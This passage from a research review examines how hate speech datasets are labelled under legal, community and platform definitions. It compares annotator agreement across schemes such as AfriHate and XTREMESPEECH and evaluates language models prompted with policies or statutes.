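| Incitement | 10 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 0.61 |
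| Both, and so punishable | 4 | 4 | 4 | 88 | 0.46 |

Experts who agree on the separate questions may therefore agree less on the final label. A project that reports agreement scores only for the separate questions will make its final labels look more reliable than they are.

The scores for inciting hatred are the most worrying, because this is the hardest legal concept in the tree. They are also uncertain, because only 14 of the 1,000 posts in the final dataset had this label. The lawyer's 101 posts may have contained just one or two, so a single disagreement could have reduced kappa to zero. The higher scores for incitement in general mostly reflect the annotators' ability to recognise calls for violence.

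### The traders' post in the decision tree

The post that calls the traders from across the river parasites and tells them to go back where they came from is a good test of the scheme. Three careful annotators might answer the questions as follows:

| Question | First annotator | Second annotator | Third annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it refer to a group? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is the group protected? | Yes, the phrase means an ethnic group | No, it means a place | Yes, the phrase means an ethnic group |
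| Does it incite violence? | No, it doesn't mention force | No | No |
| Does it incite hatred? | Yes, "parasites" stirs up hostility | Yes | No, it only expresses contempt |
| Verdict | Punishable | Not punishable | Not punishable |

The second and third annotators reach the same verdict but disagree about both the group and the hatred. With a yes-or-no label, they would appear to agree, and a majority vote would record the post as harmless. Their separate answers show that the second annotator needs to learn the local meaning of "from across the river" and that the guideline needs a rule about comparisons with parasites.

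Zufall and colleagues treat a post calling Muslims "deceitful parasites" who live off German workers as incitement to hatred, which supports the first annotator. The third annotator could still cite Zufall and colleagues' rule that contempt isn't enough, and the lack of any appeal to readers. Examples of posts that fall just short of incitement would help more here than another abstract definition.

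If the phrase meant migrants in general, the post would fail the second question, whatever the annotators thought about hatred. A team could change the list of protected groups and get a different verdict from the same answers. Zufall and colleagues made this possible by also recording attacks on groups outside the EU list, such as women, refugees and the political left. They marked a post that called for shooting people on the left as incitement to violence, but not as punishable under the EU rule.

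### A layered scheme in Malta

In *Annotating for Hate Speech*, Assimakopoulos, Vella Muskat and colleagues (2020) at the University of Malta argue that guidelines should avoid the term "hate speech" altogether and ask about features of the post instead, because annotators have different thresholds for what counts as hate speech. They developed their scheme for MaNeCo, a collection of more than 2.5 million comments from the Times of Malta's website in English, Maltese or a mixture of both.

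Annotators first decide whether a comment's attitude is positive, negative or neutral. If it is negative, they record whether it targets an individual or a group, and whether an individual is targeted for belonging to a group. They then choose from seven ways of expressing the attitude: derogatory term, generalisation, insult, sarcasm, stereotyping, suggestion and threat. For a suggestion, they also record whether it calls for violence.

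The team tested the scheme on 15 comments, mostly about migration, including three deliberately ambiguous ones. Twelve people gave each comment a yes-or-no label using the definition in Malta's Criminal Code, and another twelve used the layered scheme. Most of the 24 were academics and students. To compare the groups, the researchers converted the layered answers into yes-or-no labels. They counted a comment as hate speech if it was negative, targeted a minority or one of its members, and contained a suggestion or threat.

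Agreement was 76.8% with the simple label and 84.6% with the layers. Assimakopoulos and colleagues report that Fleiss' kappa rose from 0.54 to 0.69 and that another measure, Randolph's kappa, rose from 0.48 to 0.58. They seem to have swapped the two measures. Randolph's kappa assumes that two people choosing between two labels will agree half the time by chance, so it equals twice the observed agreement minus 1. For the simple label, that is 2 × 0.768 − 1 = 0.54, the figure they report for Fleiss' kappa. Fleiss' kappa therefore probably rose from 0.48 to 0.58, a smaller improvement than reported.

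Fifteen comments are too few to settle whether the layered method works better, and different people used the two methods. The two groups also worked from different definitions. A fixed rule about suggestions and threats determined the layered group's verdicts, while the other group had to interpret a criminal statute. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the simpler rule rather than from the layers.

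The post about the traders can count as hate speech under both the Maltese rule and the EU tree, but for different reasons. Under the EU tree, "parasites" is the likeliest evidence of incitement to hatred, and telling the traders to leave isn't incitement to violence because it doesn't mention force. Under the Maltese rule, "parasites" is only an insult, and the suggestion that the traders should leave makes the post hate speech. Without that suggestion, the post could still be hate speech under the EU tree but not under the Maltese rule.

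In the pilot, annotators agreed fairly consistently on a comment's attitude and target, but still disagreed much more about how it expressed a negative attitude. The final verdict depends on that last judgement, because annotators have to recognise a suggestion or threat. Some also admitted feeling tempted to mark a comment as negative when they disagreed with it.

More layers of questions can't resolve real ambiguity. A Nigerian woman stranded in Malta wanted to bring one of her children there, and one commenter asked the authorities to let her "unite with her daughter in Nigeria". The commenter may have sympathised with her or wanted her deported. An annotator has to choose between these readings at the first question, and every later answer depends on that choice.

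### What splitting fixes and what it leaves

Splitting the question works best for problems that a team can solve with a list or a rule. Annotators can judge how hateful a post is without also having to remember which groups a law protects. The team can see which question annotators disagree on and rewrite that part of the guideline. It can also reuse the answers about groups when a law changes, as Indonesia's did, though it would have to check whether the new law defines incitement the same way.

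Annotators still have to make a difficult judgement, mainly at the last question in the tree. They may agree that a post insults a protected group but not know whether the insult incites hatred. The Framework Decision lets member states choose to punish only conduct that is likely to disturb public order or is threatening, abusive or insulting, but Zufall and colleagues left these options out of the tree because few states use them. A team following Greek or German law would have to add a question about public order, which annotators usually can't answer from the post.

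Classifiers also perform poorly on incitement to hatred. Zufall and colleagues trained one model to predict directly whether a post was punishable, and separate models for the steps in that decision. Combining the separate models gave an F1 score of 0.42, only slightly better than the direct model's 0.39. The separate models did well at detecting groups (0.83) and incitement to violence (0.72), but scored 0.11 for incitement to hatred, partly because they had so few examples. Other researchers have since tested large language models with whole and divided versions of Section 130, in *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* (2025).

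For a team with little money, the main benefit may be that lawyers read fewer posts. Korre and colleagues' experts needed about seven hours to judge 100 tweets under three laws. At that rate, the 1,000 posts in Zufall and colleagues' dataset would take about 70 hours. But a post that doesn't mention a group can't be punishable under the EU rule, and the lay annotators' comparison of target groups covered only 392 posts that mentioned one. If lay annotators who know the local names for each group sort the posts first, the lawyers can read only the rest. The lawyers should also check a sample of the rejected posts, because an annotator who reads "from across the river" as a place rather than a group will remove the post about the traders before any lawyer sees it.

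## Labels set by native speakers and fact-checkers

Lawyers can miss an insult that people in the targeted village would recognise, so some researchers want the people who experience hateful speech to decide what counts as hateful. "It matters who is defining hate speech," says one researcher in *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a study of moderation in low-resource languages.

In *Listening to Affected Communities to Define Extreme Speech*, Maronikolakis, Wisiorek and colleagues (2022) object to leaving the definition of extreme speech to companies and governments, and argue that only people with deep local roots can find much of it. One of their examples is a Kenyan post whose writer claims to have learned that certain horrible things happen only in Luo Nyanza. The visible text has no slur or threat, but it blames the Luo and hints that they deserve retaliation.

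Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025) make a similar complaint about Africa in *AFRIHATE*. They say platforms often fail to moderate at all, or delete posts for containing a keyword without looking at the context. Moderators focus on prominent people and overlook campaigns against minorities, partly because nobody involves local communities in collecting and labelling the data.

### One definition in fifteen languages

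Muhammad and colleagues' AfriHate dataset contains 90,437 tweets from 2012 to 2023 in 15 languages. Native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, abusive or neutral. The labellers all had the same definition of hate speech, which covers threats of violence and content that "expresses hatred towards a particular group or individual" because of race, ethnicity, religion, gender, sexual orientation or "other characteristics". Abusive language is rude or insulting language meant to offend or harm an individual.

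This definition is about as open as the UN's, and nothing in it is specific to Rwanda or Ghana. Local knowledge entered the dataset through the search terms and the annotators' judgement.

Annotators also recorded whether each hateful tweet targeted ethnicity, politics, gender, disability, religion or something else. The definition doesn't name politics, but politics was a target in 2,251 of the 2,940 hateful Tigrinya tweets and 1,096 of the 1,268 in Kinyarwanda. One of the published examples of hate speech is a Yoruba tweet insulting everyone in the APC, a Nigerian political party. Meta's policy would not cover that tweet, and Ethiopia's proclamation would not cover one like it. The target counts need some caution, because in Igbo, Somali and Zulu the figure for a single target is higher than the total number of hateful tweets.

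Native speakers drew up the search terms for each language. Social media influencers also asked their followers to submit hateful words through an anonymous form, and native speakers edited lists from Hatebase and PeaceTech Lab. Many of the terms still brought in harmless tweets. *Aboki*, for example, means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected tweets by hand, some of them from public figures who often post abuse. For Swahili and Nigerian Pidgin, the team also relabelled tweets from existing datasets.

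The team trained its own annotators, and a native speaker supervised the work in each language. Three or four people labelled each tweet. In eight languages a pilot had found too few hateful or abusive tweets, so annotators first picked out likely ones from a larger pool.

| Language | Search terms | Annotators | Likely tweets picked first | Kappa | Hateful tweets | Classifier's F1 on hateful tweets |
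|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 112 | 7 | No | 0.46 | 8% | 0.33 |
| Tigrinya | 124 | 8 | No | 0.46 | 58% | 0.85 |
| Swahili | 36 | 5 | No | 0.55 | 19% | 0.88 |
| Moroccan Arabic | 41 | 3 | Yes | 0.61 | 13% or 15% | 0.69 |
| Xhosa | 219 | 3 | Yes | 0.62 | 6% | 0.72 |
| Amharic | 162 | 11 | No | 0.63 | 45% | 0.78 |
| Oromo | 285 | 9 | No | 0.63 | 46% | 0.80 |
| Nigerian Pidgin | 49 | 3 | Yes | 0.65 | 11% | 0.49 |
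| Algerian Arabic | 102 | 7 | No | 0.68 | 13% or 15% | 0.56 |
| Yoruba | 177 | 4 | No | 0.68 | 3% | 0.12 |
| Hausa | 185 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 5% | 0.73 |
| Twi | 106 | 3 | Yes | 0.75 | 11% | 0.60 |
| Igbo | 164 | 6 | Yes | 0.80 | 5% | 0.91 |
| Kinyarwanda | 626 | 3 | Yes | 0.81 | 27% | 0.79 |
| Zulu | 149 | 3 | Yes | 0.81 | 3% | 0.80 |

The shares for the two Arabic varieties are uncertain because the published tables contradict each other about which dataset is which.

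### Why some languages scored higher

Annotators agreed least in Somali and Tigrinya, followed by Swahili. Muhammad and colleagues explain only the high agreement scores, which they attribute to collecting tweets by hand or picking likely ones first. The table partly supports this explanation. Kappa averages 0.73 in the eight languages where annotators picked out likely tweets and 0.58 in the other seven. But even with this step, Xhosa and Moroccan Arabic scored only slightly above 0.6.

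Team size may also matter, since three people who label everything together can settle into shared habits more easily than the eight who worked on Tigrinya. Politics is another possible cause. The tweets span the years of the Tigray war, and annotators with different loyalties could easily disagree about how to label an insult to a party.

The choice of agreement measure exaggerates the gap between some languages. Muhammad and colleagues used Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at one third when there are three labels. But 84% of the Twi tweets had a final label of abusive, so two people labelling at random in the same proportions as the final Twi labels would agree 72% of the time. A rough recalculation using each language's final label proportions lowers the Twi score from 0.75 to about 0.40 and the Tigrinya score from 0.46 to about 0.37, so the two languages look much alike.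 Kinyarwanda, whose labels are more balanced, stays at about 0.80.

Each tweet's final label is the one that two of three or three of four annotators chose. Muhammad and colleagues also published every annotator's label for researchers who study disagreement. This gives users some of the benefits of a descriptive dataset, even though the annotators applied a given definition. Someone who distrusts a majority vote can look up the tweets on which one annotator dissented.

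Muhammad and colleagues got the best results from a language model that had already learned from text in all 15 languages, which they then trained on all the datasets together. Its average F1 was 0.78, but only 0.67 for hateful tweets alone. Languages with higher annotator agreement didn't consistently get higher scores. Tigrinya has one of the lowest kappas but one of the best scores for hateful tweets, probably because the classifier had so many examples to learn from. The Yoruba dataset has only 150 hateful tweets, and Muhammad and colleagues say that every test set contains at least 100 tweets with each label, which would leave 50 or fewer for training. Zulu has just as few but scored 0.80, so the number of examples can't fully explain the scores.

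### Fact-checkers in four countries

Maronikolakis and colleagues took their terms from anthropology. They argue that "hate speech" has become a mainly legal and political term whose meaning depends on who uses it. They prefer "extreme speech", meaning speech that pushes the boundaries of civil language, and divide it into three levels.

| Label | Meaning | Proposed response | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
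| Derogatory | Uncivil remarks about a group, a person or an institution | Moderate, but usually don't remove | "Traders from across the river always cheat you." |
| Exclusionary | Calls for or implies the exclusion of a vulnerable group | Remove in most cases | "Traders from across the river should go back where they came from." |
| Dangerous | Has a reasonable chance of triggering harm | Remove in most cases, perhaps more urgently | "Drive them out tonight," from a popular leader to an angry audience |

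A passage is dangerous only if it calls for harm, the speaker has great influence over the audience, the audience has grievances to exploit, the target is historically disadvantaged, and the message spreads through an influential medium. These conditions do not use the wording of any statute, but they resemble the Rabat factors and are just as hard to judge from text alone.

Thirteen independent fact-checkers in Brazil, Germany, India and Kenya labelled the XTREMESPEECH dataset and helped to design its annotation scheme. The project's anthropologists had interviewed them. The fact-checkers collected extreme speech they came across on social media and in messaging groups, entered it in an online form and labelled it. The dataset contains 20,297 passages, none of them neutral. It has less material in low-resource languages than the choice of countries suggests, because only 405 of the 5,181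 Kenyan passages are entirely in Swahili. The rest are in English or a mixture of languages.

Every country had the same list of protected groups: ethnic minorities, immigrants, religious minorities, sexual minorities, women, racialised groups, historically oppressed castes, indigenous groups and large ethnic groups. Fact-checkers could also enter any other group. To protect political debate, they labelled attacks on politicians, the state and established media as derogatory, so the scheme would not remove a post calling the Burmese military corrupt.

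| | Brazil | Germany | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checkers | 3 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Main listed targets | Women 42%, sexual minorities 19% | Immigrants 44%, religious minorities 24% | Religious minorities 65%, oppressed castes 16% | Large ethnic groups 45%, women 8% |
| Targets not on the list | 31% | 1% | 7% | 30% |
| Derogatory | 93% | 53% | 44% | 65% |
| Exclusionary | 2% | 47% | 28% | 20% |
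| Dangerous | 4% | 0.3% | 27% | 15% |
| Agreement on the level | 86% | 68% | 40% | 58% |
| Kappa for the level | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Kappa for the target | 0.62 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.50 |

The list of target groups fit Germany and India much better than Brazil and Kenya, where almost a third of the targets were groups not on it.

To measure agreement, fact-checkers relabelled passages that a colleague had collected, about 2,500 from each country. Overall kappa was 0.23 for the level of extremity and 0.69 for the target. Maronikolakis and colleagues attribute the low score partly to the imbalance between labels and partly to the lack of neutral passages, which are the easiest to agree on.

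The imbalance explains why 86% agreement in Brazil was little better than chance, since nearly every passage there was labelled derogatory. It doesn't explain the low agreement in India, where the labels were fairly evenly spread and the fact-checkers agreed 40% of the time, compared with about 35% expected by chance. They agreed very well on whom a passage attacked but hardly at all on how serious the attack was.

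The team's checking method probably made this worse. The fact-checker who found a passage may have known who wrote it and which group was sharing it, while the colleague saw only the text. Identifying dangerous passages depends most on such knowledge, and agreement on them was just 19% across the four countries.

In Kenya the two fact-checkers also disagreed about the Kikuyu and the Kalenjin, the ethnic groups then in power. One considered them ethnic minorities because political disputes often set them against everyone else. The other thought they were too numerous and too well represented in government to be minorities, and labelled them indigenous groups. They settled on a new label, "large ethnic group", and the team had all the affected passages relabelled. The new category became the most common target in the Kenyan data. Kenyan law protects ethnic groups whatever their size, so a lawyer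 might never have raised the question.

The new label doesn't fit well with the rule that only historically disadvantaged groups can be targets of dangerous speech. "Kikuyus" is among the most frequent words in the Kenyan passages labelled dangerous, so the fact-checkers may not have applied that rule strictly.

### Models trained in another country

Maronikolakis and colleagues trained a multilingual model on one country's passages and tested it on another's. They call the results F1 scores, but a program that always answers "derogatory" gets 100 for that label, so the figures must be the percentage of passages with each label that the model identified. The results for Kenya were:

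| Country used for training | Derogatory | Exclusionary | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | 84% | 48% | 49% |
| India | 70% | 41% | 6% |
| Germany | 83% | 29% | 0% |
| Brazil | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Maronikolakis and colleagues conclude that detecting extreme speech depends on social and cultural knowledge. That is plausible, but the language and the balance of labels also changed in the test. The Brazilian model was trained on data in which nearly every passage was labelled "derogatory", and the German model's training data had very few dangerous passages.

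A comparison between India and Kenya used only English passages, which removes the difference in language. A model trained on Indian English detected none of the dangerous Kenyan passages, while one trained on Kenyan English detected 75%. This is better evidence that local knowledge matters, although the Indian model also detected none of the dangerous Indian passages.

### The same posts in five countries

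AfriHate and XTREMESPEECH can't show whether people from different cultures would label the same post differently, because each group of annotators read different posts. Lee, Jung and colleagues tested this in *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023). They recruited 1,061 people in Australia, the United Kingdom, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Five people from each country labelled each of 1,580 English posts as hate or not hate, after reading the UN definition and some examples. A majority vote decided each country's label for a post.

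The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts, and those from four of the five matched on another 25.5%. Agreement between pairs of countries ranged from 74.0% (Singapore and South Africa) to 83.7% (Australia and the United Kingdom). Agreement was lower on posts collected in particular countries than on posts from an existing, mostly American dataset.

Two of the researchers examined 400 of the 692 disputed posts to see why annotators had disagreed. They most often attributed disputes to sarcasm, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics, swearing, and posts that required background knowledge to understand. These are guesses from the text, since the researchers didn't ask the annotators for their reasons. The two researchers' own kappa was only 0.56 before they discussed the posts.

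The figure of 56.2% makes the effect of nationality look larger than it is. Lee and colleagues pooled the 25 labels for each post, repeatedly drew two random groups of five, and compared their majority labels. The random groups agreed on about 81% of posts, while pairs of countries agreed on 78.8% on average. This difference is too consistent to be chance, but it is only about two percentage points. Much of the disagreement between countries would therefore arise between any two small groups of annotators. The gap is larger for Singapore and South Africa, at seven points, though the Singaporeans came from a different recruitment platform, which could account for part of it.

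This test is hard to repeat in low-resource languages because all the annotators have to understand the same posts. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) describes one solution, in which groups of Urdu, Spanish and English speakers all labelled 510 tweets, with translations into English where necessary. But translation can remove the connotations that make a word hateful, and the groups had trained together to align their judgements, so this would be a weak test of cultural difference.

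Other recent projects compare different posts under shared instructions. *POLAR* (2025), a multilingual dataset on political and social polarisation, reports that annotators interpreted standard guidelines through their own culture and politics, especially in the languages with lower agreement. *Cultural Targets, Structural Frames, Binding Morals* (2026) used language models to label posts in three languages spoken in Singapore. The targets of hatred varied between the language communities much more than the way writers presented those targets as a threat. If that holds elsewhere, a shared guideline could describe the types of attack while local people name the groups. However, the models disagreed about how much hate there was, so human annotators need to check the result.

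*Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) offers more direct support for community-set definitions. It finds that annotators agreed most in datasets whose categories the language community designed, and least where they applied a severity scale made for comparing countries. On this view, low agreement is evidence of a problem with the categories rather than the annotators. XTREMESPEECH uses such a scale, and its results fit the pattern. However, AfriHate gives reason for caution, because its kappas range from 0.46 to 0.81 under a single set of categories.

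### When local people share the prejudice

Native speakers may understand an insult and still not object to it. One post in Lee and colleagues' study complained that Malays behave as if they were "holier than thou" and called this sickening. Most Australian and British annotators labelled it hateful, but most Singaporeans did not. The Singaporeans may have recognised an ordinary complaint that outsiders took too seriously, or those from the Chinese majority may have grown used to such remarks about Malays, who are a minority in Singapore. The majority label alone doesn't show which explanation is right, and Lee and colleagues call for research on differences between ethnic groups within the country.

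There is good evidence that an annotator's identity affects labels. In Lee and colleagues' data, labels differed significantly by race, gender and education as well as by country. *Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) finds that the effect depends on both the annotator and the target. Transgender women were especially sensitive to hatred of gay, lesbian and bisexual people, while young adults underestimated hatred of people with impaired sight or hearing. Many of these biases appeared only occasionally. Blind spots that annotators share are more worrying than frequent disagreements, which the study found can cancel out without skewing the overall labels.

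Choosing native speakers as annotators can make such blind spots more likely, because the targets of hatred often speak another language. One AfriHate tweet in Zulu uses a derogatory word for African immigrants and warns dark-skinned people who like foreign films to stay away from eThekwini, the municipality that includes Durban. Few recent immigrants would qualify as native-speaker annotators. The annotators labelled this tweet hateful, so people outside the targeted group can recognise an attack on it. However, the immigrants did not help label the less obvious cases.

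XTREMESPEECH has a similar weakness, despite the reference to affected communities in its title. Maronikolakis and colleagues chose fact-checkers as annotators, reasoning that they are trained to be objective and regularly deal with both the people who spread extreme speech and the people it targets. That is a reasonable way to find informed annotators, but fact-checkers don't necessarily belong to the targeted groups. Both Kenyan fact-checkers were men, and the Kenyan data include 396 attacks on women. Maronikolakis and colleagues acknowledge that with so few annotators they may have missed some marginalised groups entirely.

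Recruiting members of every targeted group would be better, but a small group may have few people who are available, safe and willing to read abuse about themselves for weeks. A majority vote could also still overrule them. Teams can make better use of their time by asking them to review the guideline and the disputed posts. *Think Outside the Data* reports that local researchers often consult activists and affected communities in this way. Publishing each annotator's labels, as AfriHate does, also helps if users can tell which annotators belong to the group under attack.

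Members of a targeted group may also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of insults that communities have reclaimed, hypothesizes that agreement on posts containing slurs is low even within a community. It would be a mistake for a guideline to treat one gay annotator's view as the view of the whole community. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) recommends asking annotators to explain their interpretations to each other, so that the team learns why they differ before it settles on a label.

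### Labels that no rule supports

The other main objection, a practical one, is that a platform can't remove a post, and a prosecutor can't charge anyone, just because native speakers found the post hateful. A moderator who removed every tweet labelled hateful in the Tigrinya dataset would remove a lot of political abuse that Meta's rules allow.

Muhammad and colleagues largely accept this. They say nobody should use models trained on AfriHate to remove posts automatically, and that native or near-native speakers should be involved wherever such models are used. The labels are better suited to finding posts for a person to read. But platforms want automated detection because they have too few people who read these languages, so these conditions rule out the use that would save them the most work.

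A platform could partly solve this by using the target labels to drop the political tweets and keep the rest, but it would lose some ethnic hatred too. One tweet in the Twi dataset describes Ewe members of the NDC, a Ghanaian political party, as animals. Its published target label is politics, even though it also names an ethnic group. To catch such cases, somebody would have to reread the political tweets before discarding them.

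XTREMESPEECH comes closer to an enforceable rule, since its labels indicate whether a passage should be removed. But agreement was only 46% on passages labelled for removal, compared with 78% on the others. A user whose post was removed on this basis could reasonably object that another fact-checker would have left it up.

Teams can also have local annotators apply a strict rule. For *HateDay*, three annotators per language or country followed one detailed definition and practised on batches of 100 posts until their alpha reached 0.7, before labelling the real data. This produces labels that a platform could apply consistently, but the practice may also teach annotators to give up the local interpretations the team recruited them for. A team can check for this by keeping the uncorrected labels from the first round and asking the annotators which of their changes they agree with.

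## Language models that are given the definition

A team that has trained its annotators to apply a strict rule must relabel its posts whenever the rule changes. With a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, the team can avoid relabelling because the model can take the definition as text. The developer writes a prompt containing the definition, the post and an instruction to answer "hate speech" or "not hate speech". To switch from Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Act to Meta's policy or a community's own guideline, the developer replaces the definition in the prompt and needs no new training data.

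Giving a language model the definition of hate speech could fix a common mismatch between datasets and the rules that governments and platforms enforce. *HatePRISM* (Rizwan, Yimam and colleagues, 2025) compared the laws of 14 countries and the rules of 14 platforms with 38 papers describing hate speech datasets in 20 languages. Only 16% of the papers checked their definition against national law, and only three referred to a platform's rules.

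Putting a definition in the prompt works only if the model applies it. Training data contains a great deal of text about hate speech, so models will flag posts without any definition. Ethiopia's proclamation doesn't protect people on the basis of sexual orientation, so a model that applied it strictly would not flag "Drive gay people out of the village" as hate speech. A model that still flagged the post would be relying on what it had learned in training.

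### Models built to follow a supplied policy

Some companies now build models for this task, and OpenAI released one in October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, the model takes a policy and a post and returns a verdict with its reasoning. Anyone can download it, and ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* says that organisations can apply their own rules instead of OpenAI's. The reasoning could show a local reader whether the model took "from across the river" to mean an ethnic group or only a place.

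*CoPE* (2025) describes a smaller policy-following model. On its developers' own hate speech test, 89% of the posts it flagged broke the policy (its precision), and it flagged 93% of the posts that did (its recall). OpenAI's older GPT-4o had higher precision (97%) but lower recall (78%). CoPE's F1 score, which combines the two measures, was slightly higher, at 91% against 87%. A platform that removes posts automatically might still prefer GPT-4o, while monitors who read every flagged post might prefer CoPE. A high score under one policy also doesn't show that a model would change its answers if given a different policy.

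ShieldGemma, which is based on Google's Gemma 2, gives a probability instead of an explanation. The prompt asks whether a post violates a written policy, and the score depends on how likely the model is to answer "Yes" rather than "No". A score above 0.5 counts as a violation. The hate speech policy prohibits racial slurs but permits positive references to a protected group. A friendly use of a reclaimed slur could fall under both rules, so a model can't resolve such a case by following the policy more closely. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how moderation models handle reclaimed slurs, identifies this ambiguity.

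*Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) describes a system that retrieves passages from a long, detailed policy and bases its verdict on them, so a team can write many explanations and borderline examples. But if the system fails to retrieve the exception for quotations, for example, it may flag the traders' complaint about being called parasites.

### The same posts under different definitions

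Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, gave models the same posts with different definitions. They broke 20 existing definitions into 14 elements, such as the target or a list of protected traits, and combined these into new definitions of varying detail. They tested three small models on 3,901 English posts from each of three datasets. The scores are macro F1, given here out of 100.

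| Model | Dataset | No definition | Dataset's own definition | Best definition built from the elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | HateCheck | 84.8 | 76.7 | 80.1 |
| Llama-3 | Learning from the Worst | 72.1 | 73.9 | 74.2 |
| Llama-3 | Measuring Hate Speech | 75.9 | 74.2 | 74.7 |
| Mistral | HateCheck | 78.6 | 75.1 | 81.7 |
| Mistral | Learning from the Worst | 56.1 | 53.8 | 62.2 |
| Mistral | Measuring Hate Speech | 79.1 | 77.1 | 78.2 |
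| Flan-T5 | HateCheck | 72.2 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| Flan-T5 | Learning from the Worst | 61.0 | 62.4 | 64.2 |
| Flan-T5 | Measuring Hate Speech | 74.2 | 74.8 | 75.5 |

Giving the models a dataset's own definition lowered the score in five of the nine rows, and only Flan-T5 improved on all three datasets. The definition describes what the labels are supposed to capture, so it should have helped if the models had applied it well. Melis and colleagues suspect that Llama-3 did so well on HateCheck without a definition because the test was in its training data.

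Individual clauses in the definition had some of the intended effects. When Melis and colleagues told Mistral that attacks on someone's personality, ideas or opinions are not hate speech, its error rate on misleading but harmless posts fell from 35% to 23%, but the model missed disguised hate more often. Llama-3 wrongly flagged 94% of a group of statements that mention hateful speech in order to condemn it.

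Melis and colleagues kept the original labels, so a model could score lower because it followed the definition it was given. Bunovska's bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *The Alignment of Large Language Models' Responses to Subjective Variations* (2026), avoided this problem by relabelling the posts for each definition. The test used 3,634 English sentences, two models with about 3 billion parameters each, and six definitions: Bulgarian law, Croatian law, Meta's policy, Reddit's policy and two definitions based on Khurana and colleagues' criteria. For example, an insult to women was relabelled as harmless under the Bulgarian definition because it doesn't list gender.

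The table gives the share of harmless sentences that each model wrongly flagged, before and after Bunovska added the definition to the prompt.

| Definition | Flan-T5 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian law | 66% → 54% | 82% → 77% |
| Croatian law | 43% → 29% | 66% → 56% |
| Meta | 43% → 32% | 66% → 70% |
| Reddit | 54% → 39% | 74% → 68% |
| Criteria, inclusions only | 60% → 51% | 78% → 77% |
| Criteria, with exclusions | 60% → 49% | 78% → 78% |

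The definitions mostly improved the models' labels, but not enough. They changed between 5% and 10% of the labels and never raised F1 by as much as 0.05. When Flan-T5 received the Bulgarian definition, 91% of its changes were corrections, but when Qwen received Meta's much longer policy, 62% of its changes were new mistakes. Qwen still flagged 77% of the sentences that the Bulgarian definition left out, so the low rate of change can't be explained by its labels having already matched the definition. This is good evidence that the model relied heavily on what it had learned in training. Much larger models might do better, and real posts might give different results from short test sentences.

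In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) tried to measure this reliance on training directly. They had Llama-3.1 and Mistral decide whether to remove each of 500 English tweets, first without a policy and then under two opposite ones. Under the permissive policy, which removed only explicit dehumanisation, Llama reversed 51% of its earlier decisions to remove a tweet and Mistral reversed 73%. Under the restrictive policy, which removed slurs and anything offensive, they reversed 48% and 58% of their earlier decisions to leave a tweet up. Barreto and colleagues count the decisions that did not change as resistance.

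These percentages are hard to interpret because the method assumes that the policy should have reversed every one of those decisions. Llama had originally left up 127 tweets. The published subgroup results imply that 99 of these were labelled neither hateful nor offensive, so even the restrictive policy gave no reason to remove them. Under that policy, Llama removed 61 of the 127 tweets, including at least 33 of those 99, and the study counts these mistaken removals as successes.

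The same problem affects the results for fine-tuning. Barreto and colleagues trained Llama on 1,500 examples labelled under the restrictive policy and report that its success rate fell from 48% to 21%. But the subgroup results imply that the trained model left up 94 of the 99 harmless tweets and removed 22 of the other 28, so it was probably applying the policy better than the prompted model had. For this policy at least, the model seems to have learned something from labelled examples that it did not get from the written rule alone.

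### Prompts that quote a statute

Early results with statutes were uneven. In 2024, Korre and colleagues asked two models to rate the 100 tweets that their legal experts had judged, on a four-point scale from "not prosecutable" to "prosecutable". The figures below are the average distance from the experts' combined label, where 0 is perfect and 3 is the worst. The last row is calculated from the experts' labels.

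| | Greek law | Italian law | UK law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 without the law | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.31 |
| Qwen2 with the law | 1.24 | 1.07 | 1.51 |
| Llama 3 without the law | 1.58 | 1.84 | 1.72 |
| Llama 3 with the law | 1.74 | 1.94 | 1.42 |
| Always answering "not prosecutable" | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Adding the law reduced the error in three of the six comparisons and increased it in the other three. A program that gave the same answer every time would have beaten both models. Examples helped more. Qwen2's error fell to 0.57 when the prompt included the Italian law and 12 labelled tweets. Korre and colleagues concluded that the models often relied more on their training than on the law. The experts had often disagreed, so the labels were an uncertain standard.

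More recent work on German law has tried to give models more usable legal information. In 2025, *Conditioning Large Language Models on Legal Systems?* had models judge posts under Section 130, using prompts with legal knowledge that ranged from abstract to concrete. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a competition on German defamation law, reports that concrete legal knowledge and labelled examples both helped, but the method of choosing the examples barely mattered. Another entry, *Nürnberg NLP @ GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), includes a prompt that defines insult, malicious gossip and defamation and states that the criminal-law standard is decisive, "not subjective feeling".

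The best results come from von Cossel (2026), in *Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping*, which doesn't ask the model for a verdict. Legal experts first turn the main offence in Section 130 into a tree of yes-or-no questions, much as Zufall and colleagues did with EU law. The model answers each question separately, and an ordinary program combines the answers:

- Does the post incite hatred, or call for violent or arbitrary measures?
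- Does it target a protected group, a section of the population, or a person for belonging to one?
- Is it likely to disturb the public peace?

All three answers must be yes. With ordinary prompting, only 34% to 49% of the posts that models flagged as illegal were illegal. With the tree, 80% to 86% were, and the models found 82% to 89% of the illegal posts.

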